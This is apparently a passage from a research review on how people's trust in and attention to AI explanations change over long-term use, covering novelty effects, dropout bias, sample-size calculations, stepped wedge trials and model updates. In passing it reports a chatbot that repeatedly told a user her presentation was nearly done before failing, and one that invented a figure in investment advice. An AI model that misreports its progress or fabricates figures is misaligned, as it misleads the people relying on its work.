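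There is little evidence on whether people keep reading an assistant's reasoning after months of use. *Designing KRIYA* (2026) presents a well-being assistant that shows the reasoning behind its interpretations. Participants said that seeing this reasoning helped them treat its suggestions as possibilities rather than verdicts, and several could accept occasional mistakes if the assistant showed its uncertainty. But they only imagined long-term use. They also cared how much mental effort the assistant required, so they might well skip the reasoning once the assistant became familiar.

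### Chatbot users who carried on despite errors

People may also keep using a system they don't understand and know to be unreliable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices, and interviewed 12 again remotely. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

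Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and these participants did not use it much less after it made mistakes. A business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the presentation was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult. A medical student discovered that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. This did not bother him because, he said, he had never trusted it in the first place.

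Beacock and colleagues argue that the usual theories of trust, in which people adopt reliable systems and abandon unreliable ones, don't explain this behaviour. It is easier to understand if trust and reliance are separate. If a chatbot saves someone 20 minutes on each of nine tasks and wastes an hour on the tenth, they still save two hours overall. They can sensibly keep using it without trusting any particular answer, as long as they catch bad answers before those answers do harm.

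A lawyer in the study said that AI can present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct. She used it anyway, so explanations could help her by making errors easier to spot rather than by persuading her to adopt it.

Beacock and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the gains in capability people felt may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skill. One participant got stuck repeatedly asking a chatbot to revise her emails, then blamed herself for wasting time. People who blame themselves when an AI fails have little reason to ask why it failed.

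### The people who are missing

Because Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, they could not have met anyone who had given up on chatbots after a serious error. This matters a great deal for the claim that errors don't reduce use. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 1,000 people start using a chatbot:

| | No serious error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 600 | 400 |
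| Gave up | 60 (10%) | 200 (50%) |
| Still using it | 540 | 200 |

In this example, people who experience a serious error are five times as likely to give up. But if researchers interview 51 of the 740 who remain, about 14 of them will have had a serious error, and all 14 will truthfully say that it didn't make them give up. The real effect of errors could be much smaller than in this example, but researchers can't measure it by interviewing only current users.

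Kim and colleagues also note that past users of Merlin, or people who never used it, might have answered differently from their participants, who never described deciding against using the app in everyday life. Those people might also want different explanations. Someone who deleted the app after several obviously wrong answers may have wanted to know why it gave them, while those who kept using it had found ways to work around its mistakes.

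This problem is less severe at a company, where employees often can't stop using a system. But a planner who hated the logistics system could have changed jobs and missed the interviews held years later.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring people from the beginning. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students rated their trust in the coding assistant Copilot after first using it and again after a longer project. Increases in trust were more common after the first use, and decreases were more common after the project (p = 0.03). Among students whose trust rose at first, 48.6% reported a further rise after the project and 40.0% reported a fall. Continued use therefore does not automatically increase trust, although the students' trust might have grown eventually, as the logistics experts' did over several years.

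### What people remember

Even people who stay can describe only what they noticed and remember. A doctor who accepted a wrong recommendation and never found out will not mention the mistake in an interview. The methods also favour striking events. Beacock and colleagues asked for noteworthy experiences, and the Merlin users were people who could give vivid accounts of the app's successes and failures. An explanation that saved someone a few seconds each day would probably not come up.

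Striking events are still worth recording. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research by Kujala and colleagues showing that meaningful good and bad experiences shape how people evaluate a system over time. But a memorable event can affect someone's opinion far more than it affects their daily work.

It is also hard to remember how much one trusted something several years ago. A planner who is happy with a system today may underestimate how much they trusted it at the start, and so report more growth in trust than there was. Repeated surveys avoid this problem, and can also reveal opposite changes that a single question about trust would combine. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey of AI users, whose ratings of AI's reliability rose over time while their average rating of data safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9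 in the third.

Even accurate memories would not show what caused a change. The logistics experts may have come to trust their system because they understood it better, because it made fewer mistakes after years of improvements, or because their colleagues had accepted it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the experts with similar planners who had a different version of the system or a different explanation of it.

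Observation can at least correct what people say about their own behaviour. In the cancer service, the researchers saw that a dosimetrist who would normally draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. When they asked about it, she said, "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering."

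## Novelty effects and declining attention to explanations

Researchers could tell from a log of visits that households had stopped checking their smart home dashboards, but not whether the households had learned enough or lost interest. People can safely skip an explanation once they have learned enough, but they may miss something they need if they have only lost interest.

A novelty effect, which fades with exposure, is easy to confuse with other changes. Suppose a clerk spends 20 seconds on each explanation in week one and two seconds in week six. This could be a novelty effect, if the explanations were interesting mainly because they were new. But the clerk may also have learned where to look, and now take in the same information in two seconds. The clerk may be bored with the study and rushing through all of it. Or the clerk may understand the system so well that another explanation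 would hardly ever change a decision, in which case skipping it is rational.

Reading times alone can't separate these causes, but a few extra measures could help:

| Why reading time fell | Can the clerk say what the last explanation contained? | Can the clerk predict the system's output? | Effort on the rest of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty has faded | Probably not | Not necessarily | Unchanged |
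| Learning to read explanations faster | Yes | Probably | Unchanged |
| Boredom with the study | Probably not | Not necessarily | Lower |
| Rational decision to stop | Probably not | Yes | Unchanged |

A decline can also have several causes at once. Office staff filled in 29 of their 43 short surveys in the first two of six weeks. They may have lost interest in the screens outside managers' doors, or just in the surveys.

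### A one-point benefit that disappears

A simple model shows how novelty can mislead a single-session study. Suppose people rate a system with explanations at 4.5 + 1.0 × e^(−t) after t weeks, and the same system without explanations at a steady 4.5. The novelty bonus starts at 1.0 and halves about every five days, so the rating with explanations falls toward 4.5.

| Time | With explanations | Without | Difference |
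|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 5.50 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| One week | 4.87 | 4.50 | 0.37 |
| Two weeks | 4.64 | 4.50 | 0.14 |
| Three weeks | 4.55 | 4.50 | 0.05 |

A single-session study would show that explanations raise ratings by one point, although almost none of that increase lasts three weeks. A three-week study that averaged all its ratings would still show a benefit of about 0.32 points.

The novelty effect would cancel out if the versions with and without explanations were equally new to people and benefited equally from being new. This is more likely in a laboratory, where participants have used neither version. The problem is bigger when a company adds explanations to software its staff already know, because only the explanations are new.

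A falling difference doesn't prove that the whole benefit was novelty, either. Suppose the explanations also have a real benefit that grows with practice as 0.5 × (1 − e^(−t)). The difference on day one is still 1.0, but it now settles at about half a point. Someone who saw only the decline might abandon explanations that were becoming more useful.

### Robots that attract the wrong customers

Researchers have studied novelty effects most in human-robot interaction, and a Dutch supermarket experiment shows how ratings can fail to reveal them. For *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?*, Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues (2024) put a talking robot beside the wine shelf of a small shop in Amsterdam for three weeks. Customers told it what kind of wine they wanted and how much they would pay, and it suggested three bottles. Of the 1,396 customers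 observed, 265 used the robot. The 131 who filled in a short survey gave it an average of 3.81 out of 5 and rated it fairly high for usefulness and trustworthiness.

However, only 44 of the 222 customers who bought wine had used the robot. Based on the published counts, about 28% of the people who walked past it bought wine, compared with 8% of those who stopped. The robot mostly attracted people who weren't shopping for wine, so their good ratings are weak evidence of its value as an adviser. Hindriks and colleagues think many used it out of curiosity. They also point out that the shop had a limited range and that most wine buyers already knew which bottle they wanted, so the robot might have had little success even after it became familiar. The counts are totals for the three weeks, so they can't show whether interest faded.

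Showing a novelty effect requires following the same people over time, and *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that few studies of robots in public places do so. Evidence from repeated sessions mostly points to declining engagement. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites one study in which children responded less socially to robot tutors over several sessions, and another in which children grew more bored with robots at school. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's interest in a task fell after their second interaction with a chatbot, compared with people who had a human partner. The comparison makes boredom with the task itself a less likely cause. The result suggests that novelty may depend on the number of encounters rather than the number of weeks.

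People respond less to robots over time partly because they learn how the robots behave. In the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), robots could steer people's behaviour over a handful of interactions but lost this influence as people adapted to them. The same person can both learn and become less attentive. *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) describes a participant who felt better prepared in later sessions but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable.

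Smedegaard (2022), in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, objects to treating novelty as noise in the data. Other researchers had advised letting people try a robot before data collection so that the novelty would wear off, but Smedegaard argues that this wastes information. Social robots seem both alive and not alive, so people who meet one have to work out what sort of thing it is, and their early reactions show how they do this. The argument probably applies less to a list of reasons beside a loan application, because few people would think of the list as alive. But first encounters with explanations can also have lasting effects. The office worker who believed that the manager set the screen by remote control held that theory throughout the study, and a researcher who discarded the first week would not have seen it form.

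### What online companies find

Online companies can measure changes over time more precisely because they randomly assign huge numbers of users to different versions of a product and record users' daily behavior. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on that button and by 27% on the one next to it. The increase then shrank rapidly from day to day.

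Sadeghi and colleagues call this a novelty effect, but they attribute it to users' confusion. People who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking, tried the next button to see if that had changed as well, and eventually learned to stop, which is learning in the terms used here. The early clicks didn't mean that people liked the change, and Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying them.

In their other example, about 300,000 users of a Microsoft application saw a special page about what was new after an update, and a similar number saw the regular page with a small notice. The group shown the special page had 5.1% fewer views of the regular page over the first three days, but by the third week the difference was 1.2% and no longer significant. However, the special page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated application, so its effect would have shrunk as people opened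 the application again, even if nobody's interest or knowledge changed.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that the size of an effect commonly changes after the first few days but that its direction rarely reverses. In one Pinterest experiment, badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. A Netflix analysis of 200 experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases.

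This is only partly reassuring for short studies. A short experiment at these companies usually lasts three days to three months, far longer than a 20-minute study on a crowdsourcing site. The companies also mostly measure clicks, visits and revenue, and an explanation could keep people coming back without helping them notice a wrong answer.

### How much people read in the first place

The most direct evidence on declining attention would be a log of how often the same people open explanations over several months, but the available logs mostly cover one session or give only totals. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) reports a 14-day test of reasons for recommended articles with users of the Dutch news app Blendle. Users looked at only three or four reasons for every 100 articles they read, and those who looked at any reasons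 averaged fewer than two over the 14 days.

Users viewed the explanations so rarely that there could have been little gradual decline. Some may have looked only once, out of curiosity, and others only when a recommendation seemed odd. Users also had little at stake, since they could get a refund for an article they didn't like.

In a tutoring system, students' attention to explanations fell within a single session. Bahel et al. (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tracked the eyes of 20 students as they solved problems with AI hints. The researchers had chosen students who scored low on conscientiousness and enjoyment of effortful thinking. Each hint came with a page explaining why the student had received it. The students looked at this page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds on each of the first three occasions, and for 0.8 to 5 seconds on each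 of the next three.

Bahel et al. suggest that students needed less time because parts of the explanation stayed the same from hint to hint. Seven students dismissed a message asking them to keep reading, but four of them had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations. This looks more like learning, or a sensible decision to stop, than lost interest. Students also received different numbers of hints, so the later figures may come from fewer people, perhaps those struggling most.

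People may also never open explanations, for reasons unrelated to novelty wearing off. In a comparison group that had to click a button to see explanations, nine of 16 students didn't open any. Four saw no need for them, three hadn't noticed the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem.

The strongest evidence of low attention from the start comes from Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked online workers to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Of the 283 people analysed, 211 saw explanations as highlighted data, a bar chart or text, and 72 saw none. The median time for the final answer, with both groups included, was 5.9 seconds. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on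 the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This figure probably overstates how careless people were, because the instruction was in the easiest case. Everyone tested had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one.

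People were right in 75.1% of the final answers they gave in under two seconds and 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't show that reading the explanations made anyone less accurate. But reading them didn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. Participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they had been right (73.3%) as when it was right and they had been wrong (76.7%).

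The study does not show whether reading times fell between the first case and the fifteenth, but it illustrates why researchers need a baseline. If nurses open 5% of explanations after six months, they may have become used to the explanations (habituation), or they may have opened just as few in the first week.

People do pay attention to some explanations. *XNLI* (2023) describes software that lets people ask questions about data in ordinary language and shows how it interpreted each question. Unlike Spillner and colleagues' participants, people using this software checked the explanations about as often when a result was expected (125 of 149 results) as when it was not (79 of 95). One likely reason is that they could use the explanations to correct the software's interpretation.

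Paying more attention to explanations doesn't always mean learning more from them. In the tutoring study, the two students in the comparison group who spent by far the most time on explanations learned very little. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports that hovering and clicking on explanations did not correlate with understanding, because both curious and confused people do it. A fall in clicks over several weeks could mean that people are less confused.

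### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to deal with novelty is to discard the first part of the data. One company in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop ignores the first few days. This assumes that the researcher knows when the novelty has worn off, but there is no standard waiting time. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines long-term interaction as lasting beyond the period in which novelty fades, which is sensible but doesn't specify a number of weeks. In the model above, discarding the first week of a three-week study only reduces the false benefit from 0.32 to 0.16. Discarding early data also removes the period when people learn fastest.

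With staggered start dates, researchers don't need to choose a cut-off. They randomly divide staff into groups that start getting explanations at different times. Suppose one group starts immediately, another starts after three weeks, and both answer the same questionnaires throughout. In the model, the early group rates the system at 4.55 at three weeks, and the late group rates it at 5.50. Both groups have been in the study equally long, so boredom with it should affect them about equally, as should anything else that happened that month. The gap of 0.95 is then due to the early group's three weeks with the explanations.

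This comparison is valid only if the late group hasn't already seen the explanations on a colleague's screen, which is doubtful in a shared office. It also can't separate fading novelty from learning, because the early group has had three weeks to learn how the system works. Testing how well both groups predict the system's output would help separate the two. If the early group reads less but predicts better, its members may no longer need to read as much.

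Sadeghi and colleagues propose using difference-in-differences, as in the Zara study. This method needs only two groups. If everyone got tired of the questionnaires and all ratings dropped by an extra 0.2 over three weeks, the drop would cancel out and the estimate would still be 0.95.

The method can also require fewer participants. Under Sadeghi and colleagues' formulas, a three-week study needs half as many participants with this method as with a staggered design that starts a new group every week, if each person's ratings in different weeks correlate at 0.5. But the method assumes that outside events affect both groups alike. If a busy month makes staff skip explanations, ratings may fall only in the group that has them, and the researcher would mistake the effect of workload for fading novelty.

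Researchers can also withdraw explanations for a while and then restore them. If the explanations clearly improved decisions at first and decisions stay as good without them, people have probably learned what they needed. If decisions get worse, people were still using the explanations, however briefly they looked at them. A burst of interest that fades within days of the explanations' return would suggest a novelty effect. These interpretations assume that people don't forget during the break what they had learned, and that removing the explanations doesn't annoy them or make them more careful. The method also works poorly when the system rarely makes errors.

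The quickest method is to compare new users with experienced ones, but this assumes that the two groups differ only in experience. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that the people with the longest exposure are likely to be the most loyal. Suppose 30 of 100 new users each open half of all explanations and the other 70 each open 10%, for an average of 22%. If half of the less interested users leave and everyone else stays, the average rises to 28%, even though nobody has changed their habits. This increase could hide a real decline in attention among those who stayed.

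## Practical obstacles to long and real-world studies, and designs that reduce them

Researchers often need large groups of people who stay in a study for weeks to separate the effects of fading novelty from those of learning, and few workplaces can supply them. In workplaces, colleagues also talk to each other, developers update the software, and nobody may ever find out which advice was wrong. Researchers can reduce most of these obstacles, but reducing one often makes another worse.

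### How many people a study needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between staff who see explanations and staff who don't. If scores on a reliance test have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a difference of 5 points. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for the number of people in each group:

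n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 and an exact calculation gives 64.

In a workplace study, the researcher may have to assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to each condition. Members of a team share a manager and similar cases, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. The required number of participants therefore rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the team size and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of variation in scores that lies between teams. With teams of ten and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. If 30% of participants will drop out, the researcher also has to divide the required number by 0.7.

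Measuring each person several times reduces the number of participants needed, because one unusual day then has less effect on a person's average score. If a person's five scores correlate with each other at 0.6, their average has (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68 times the variance of a single score.

| Step | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect half a standard deviation | | 64 |
| Assign whole teams of ten | 64 × 1.45 | 93 |
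| Allow for 30% dropping out | 93 / 0.7 | 133 |
| Average five scores per person | 133 × 0.68 | about 90 |

The last figure is too low because repeated measurements reduce only the variation within a person, as *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* explains. Lasting differences between teams remain, and allowing for them raises the figure to about 104. The figure before it, 133, is too high unless whole teams drop out together. If individuals leave independently, a formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives about 121.

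Averaging repeated measurements reduces the sample a study needs, but each extra measurement soon adds little. In *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size*, Smedslund, Zangi and colleagues (2013) tested this with 71 arthritis patients who reported their symptoms and wellbeing every two weeks. Averaging two reports cut the required sample by 15%, three by 21% and five by 27%. For fatigue and self-care, the fourth and fifth reports gave no further saving.

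An average over several weeks also can't show whether an effect fades, just as average trust can't show how trust changed during a session. To compare week one with week five, researchers need enough participants in both weeks. *Sample size variation in single-time post-dose assessment vs multi-time post-dose assessment* found that adding more time points did not reduce the sample needed for such a comparison.

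The field studies of mental models were small. The office study had eight people in two groups of four, which gave it 80% power only if the groups differed by about 2.4 standard deviations. The hospital study had 31 people, all with access to explanations. If researchers had split them into two groups, they could have reliably detected a difference of about one standard deviation, before allowing for dropout or similarity between members of the same team.

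The true effect may be smaller than half a standard deviation. Naqvi and colleagues report that when studies in health education compare two active teaching methods, the difference is often only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Adding an explanation to advice that people already receive could easily have an effect that small. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the same teams and dropout takes more than 800 people per group.

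### People who leave

Dropout in long studies can far exceed 30%. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a one-month study of AI-generated exercise videos, the number of participants fell from 31 to 15. At that rate, the researcher in the example would need to recruit 192 people per group to finish with 93. By comparison, the online experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) lost between 0.9% and 11.6% of each group after random assignment.

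Recruiting more people can make up for the number of participants who drop out, but it doesn't replace the kinds of people who left. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed museum professionals' views of AI from 2023 to 2026, as its panel shrank from 23 to 19 people. The only two collection researchers left before the 2025 interviews, and one of them had been among the strongest critics of AI. According to the paper, their departure may partly explain why resistance seemed to decline.

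Researchers often check whether dropout has biased a study by comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), a study at a state transport department, found no significant differences between the two groups in trust or in how useful they expected the AI to be. The paper concludes that dropout was largely random. But both groups gave these answers before the pilot began, and people who started with the same level of trust may have been more likely to drop out if they then had a worse experience with the AI.

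Usage logs can help researchers interpret dropout because, with a participant's consent, logging can continue after the participant stops filling in questionnaires. If someone stops answering in week three but still opens explanations every day, researchers can rule out that they gave up on the system. Researchers can also ask everyone who leaves the study a single question about why they left.

### Colleagues who talk

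If a study gives explanations to one nurse but not to the nurse at the next desk, the first may tell the second what she has learned about the system's mistakes. The difference between the two groups then shrinks, even if the explanations work well.

Assigning whole teams reduces this problem but, in the example, requires 45% more people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the effect would spread between colleagues if individuals were assigned instead. If spreading removed a fifth of the difference between groups, the difference would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the study would need 100 people per group instead of 64, more than the 93 needed with whole teams. If it removed less than about 17%, assigning individuals would take fewer people, but the study would still underestimate the benefit.

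*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the health provider Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that gives clinicians feedback while they see patients. Penda randomized individual clinicians, giving the tool to half of those in each clinic. This made the groups comparable within each clinic, but clinicians with the tool could easily share what they learned from it with colleagues who didn't have it. Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. Researchers could therefore compare how both groups handled the same kinds of situation.

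### Errors that are rare or never discovered

An organisation may record every recommendation its staff accepted but not know which ones were wrong, and for some decisions it will never find out. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, call this partial ground truth.

One remedy is to have experts review a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, which could sway them. If errors are rare, experts who review a random sample spend most of their time on cases the AI got right. Suppose a system gives 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. Experts who review 1,000 at random will find about 50 errors. Suppose a second model gives a different answer in 1,000 of the cases, and the system is wrong in 300 of these. Experts who review 500 of these 1,000 cases and 500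 of the other 9,000 will find about 150 errors in the first set and 11 in the second.

The sample over-represents disputed cases, so the researcher has to weight the results. Each disputed case in the sample counts as two cases and each of the others as 18, which gives an estimate of 150 × 2 + 11 × 18 = 498 errors, very close to the true number. The researcher can use the same weights to estimate how often staff accepted wrong advice. This estimate is uncertain, because 11 errors in the sample represent about 200, but leaving out the undisputed cases would miss the errors that both models make.

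Expert review works less well when experts disagree. In radiation planning, for instance, several plans may be acceptable for the same patient. The researcher can then either count only clear mistakes or measure how far each decision falls outside the range of the experts' answers.

### Planting errors and withholding explanations

Errors can be rare, so researchers plant them in laboratory studies. Planting errors in live medical advice could injure patients. It is safer to mix in past cases whose outcomes are known, because a wrong decision on them affects nobody. Staff should be told that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so they may perform better in the study than in their ordinary work.

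Withholding explanations from a comparison group is usually less dangerous, but it still needs justification. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, argue that if the main purpose of an intervention is research, delaying it for some groups is ethical only when its benefits are truly uncertain. The benefits of explanations often are. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations improve clinicians' performance, six found no effect and two found harm.

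The case for a comparison is also strong when an organisation has already decided to introduce explanations but can't train everyone at once. Some teams have to wait anyway, so researchers need only ask that the order be random. This design, in which every team eventually gets the intervention, is called a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it particularly when an intervention will probably do more good than harm, or when it can't be introduced everywhere at once.

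In this example with four groups of teams, adherence rises by two percentage points a month for reasons unrelated to explanations, and explanations add four points. Bold figures mark the months with explanations.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | **66%** | **68%** | **70%** | **72%** |
| B | 60% | 62% | **68%** | **70%** | **72%** |
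| C | 60% | 62% | 64% | **70%** | **72%** |
| D | 60% | 62% | 64% | 66% | **72%** |

The average is 70% with explanations and 62% without. This eight-point difference is twice the real effect, because the months with explanations came later on average. Comparing groups within the same month gives the correct difference of four points. In month three, for example, A and B are at 68% and C and D are at 64%. Hargreaves and colleagues therefore advise researchers to account for time and to rely mainly on the period when some groups have the intervention and others are still waiting.

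*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that the design can also show whether an effect changes with experience. Staggered start dates are used in a similar way to detect novelty effects. In this example, groups A and D have the same adherence in month five, so the effect has neither grown nor faded.

A stepped wedge trial is hard to run. Researchers have to repeat the training for each group and keep the waiting teams interested, and managers may want to let an enthusiastic team start earlier. If managers choose the order, the early teams may differ from the late ones, just as the first countries to get Zara's pricing system may have differed from later ones.

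### Models that change during the study

Developers can replace a model before a long study ends. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured language models from five providers at three points in time. By May 2026, the hosting service had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, from the type of access the study used. A dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025 remained available for all three measurements. Researchers can protect a study by choosing a dated version or by running a model on their own computers.

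An update can change an AI's explanations even when its answers stay the same. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how people react to this in three online experiments. Participants handled 30 cases with an AI's help, giving their own answer to each before seeing the AI's. Each explanation named the two features that most influenced the AI's answer. After 15 cases, participants learned that the AI was being updated, and they filled in a questionnaire while they waited.

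After the update, the explanations shared all, about half or almost none of their features with those the old model would have given, depending on the participant's group. The AI's answers were identical in all three groups, so any differences between the groups had to come from the explanations.

In the first experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other two, they predicted whether borrowers would default. Wang and Yin had first asked 184 people which facts about a loan mattered. Most thought that income, credit score and loan size did, but that the borrower's state and the month of the loan did not. A large change made the AI's explanations more sensible in one loan experiment, where it started with the irrelevant features, and less sensible in the other, where it started with the relevant ones.

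| Experiment | Participants | Agreement with the AI | Trust rating | Satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 361 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, explanations became more sensible | 394 | No reliable effect | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) |
| Loans, explanations became less sensible | 412 | No reliable effect | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

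The numbers are differences, in standard deviations, between the group whose explanations changed most and the group whose explanations did not change, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Both intervals for trust just include zero. The evidence is clearer among people who had correctly answered three questions about how the old model worked. Their trust rose by 0.52 when the explanations became more sensible and fell by 0.52 when they became less sensible, and neither interval included zero.

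People who noticed a bigger change tended to think the AI had become more accurate, although the size of the change was unrelated to its accuracy and nobody received feedback. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume an update is an improvement. If so, a company could make its model seem better just by changing its explanations.

Wang and Yin made the changes unusually obvious, and argue that subtler ones would be even less likely to affect how often people follow advice. This is reasonable for similarly short tasks, since the typical participant finished in 11 to 13 minutes. Participants who saw 15 cases without feedback could not learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, so they had no such knowledge for the update to make outdated. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they followed the right advice. Wang and Yin leave open how the changes affect the match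 between people's trust and the model's accuracy, and suggest it as a question for further work.

Real updates usually change a model's answers as well as its explanations. Wang and Yin cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people made worse decisions after an update introduced errors in cases the old model had got right. If researchers freeze the model during a long study, they can rule out updates as the cause of any change in behaviour. But after a year they would be studying how people use an outdated product that a real company would have improved, and freezing a medical model with a known fault could be dangerous. If they allow updates, they may not be able to tell whether behaviour changed because of experience or because of the new version.

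Updating the AI on the same day for the groups with and without explanations removes part of the problem, because researchers can then use difference-in-differences to subtract any change that affected both groups equally. If agreement with the AI falls further in the group with explanations, people may have tired of the explanations, or the update may have made the explanations less convincing.

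To test whether a model update changed how often users agree with the AI, researchers can randomly assign teams to get the update in different months. If agreement drops in each team just after its own update, the update is the likely cause. Researchers can also keep the old model running in shadow mode and use the log to see exactly which recommendations changed. This works for one or two updates a year, but not for a product that changes every week.

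### When only one workplace takes part

A hospital with a single radiology department can't assign departments at random. It can instead use an interrupted time series, in which researchers measure the same outcome many times before and after a change and look for a break in the trend. Suppose adherence has been rising by half a percentage point a week and should reach 70% in week 21, when the department introduces explanations. If it reaches 74% instead, the estimated effect is four points. If the trend predicts 74.5% for week 30 and adherence is 75.5%, the estimated effect has shrunk to one point.

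The earlier measurements show that adherence was already rising, which a single measurement before the change would miss. But anything else that happens in week 21, such as a model update or a new head of department, could also cause a jump. A second department that doesn't get explanations can reveal changes that affected the whole hospital. The method also needs a measure that the organisation was already recording, since nobody can go back and collect it.

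### Measuring without changing what people notice

Regular questions can change the behaviour that researchers want to study. A clerk who has to explain every Friday how the system works may start paying more attention to it during the week. The museum study's researchers acknowledge that yearly interviews may have made people notice AI more, or rehearse a story about how their views had developed. They stayed neutral and did not share the questions in advance, but they note that this only reduced the risk.

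Researchers can measure how repeated questioning affects participants by randomly assigning some to answer questions every week and others to answer only at the end. If the first group understands the system better in the final test, they probably learned something from the questions themselves. Researchers get less detail about the second group, so this design suits studies that also have logs.

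Brief surveys at the moment of use rely less on memory and can take only a few seconds. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians rated 362 individual sepsis alerts. Thirty percent of the nurses and 9% of the other clinicians said that an alert had led them to change a patient's care. Asking about individual alerts tied the answers to particular patients, which a general question about whether alerts are useful would not have done. But asking "Why did you accept this?" may make someone reconsider the next recommendation, so the question should appear for only a small random sample of decisions.

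Software can log overrides without asking users any questions. For each recommendation, it can record the model version, whether the user opened the explanation, what the user decided and how long it took. It could also offer a short list of reasons for overriding, including "I know something the system doesn't" and "I don't understand the recommendation". Busy staff may click the first reason, so researchers should vary the order and interview people about a few cases. Researchers can't use overrides to find wrong advice that people accepted, so the log works best together with expert review.

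Mitchell and colleagues note two problems with logs. People who know researchers are recording them may behave differently, and free text can contain more private information than users agreed to share. For long studies, they recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revisit their decision during the study instead of signing one form at the start.

### Access and reusable experiments

Many of these designs depend on an organisation sharing its data, which it may have little reason to do. A study takes up staff time and could show that an expensive system doesn't work. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, point out that universities and companies also differ in their goals and timelines. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies hold most of the data on long-term chatbot use. Some researchers therefore ask users to donate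 their chat histories, but those who agree may not be typical.

Adding research to a change an organisation already plans to make is often easier, as with Penda's introduction of AI Consult. Penda began with an induction period in which clinicians got used to the tool and staff adjusted it to avoid too many alerts. By watching clinicians at work, staff also discovered that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback, which earlier testing had missed. Without this period, researchers might have attributed the effects of these delays to the tool's advice.

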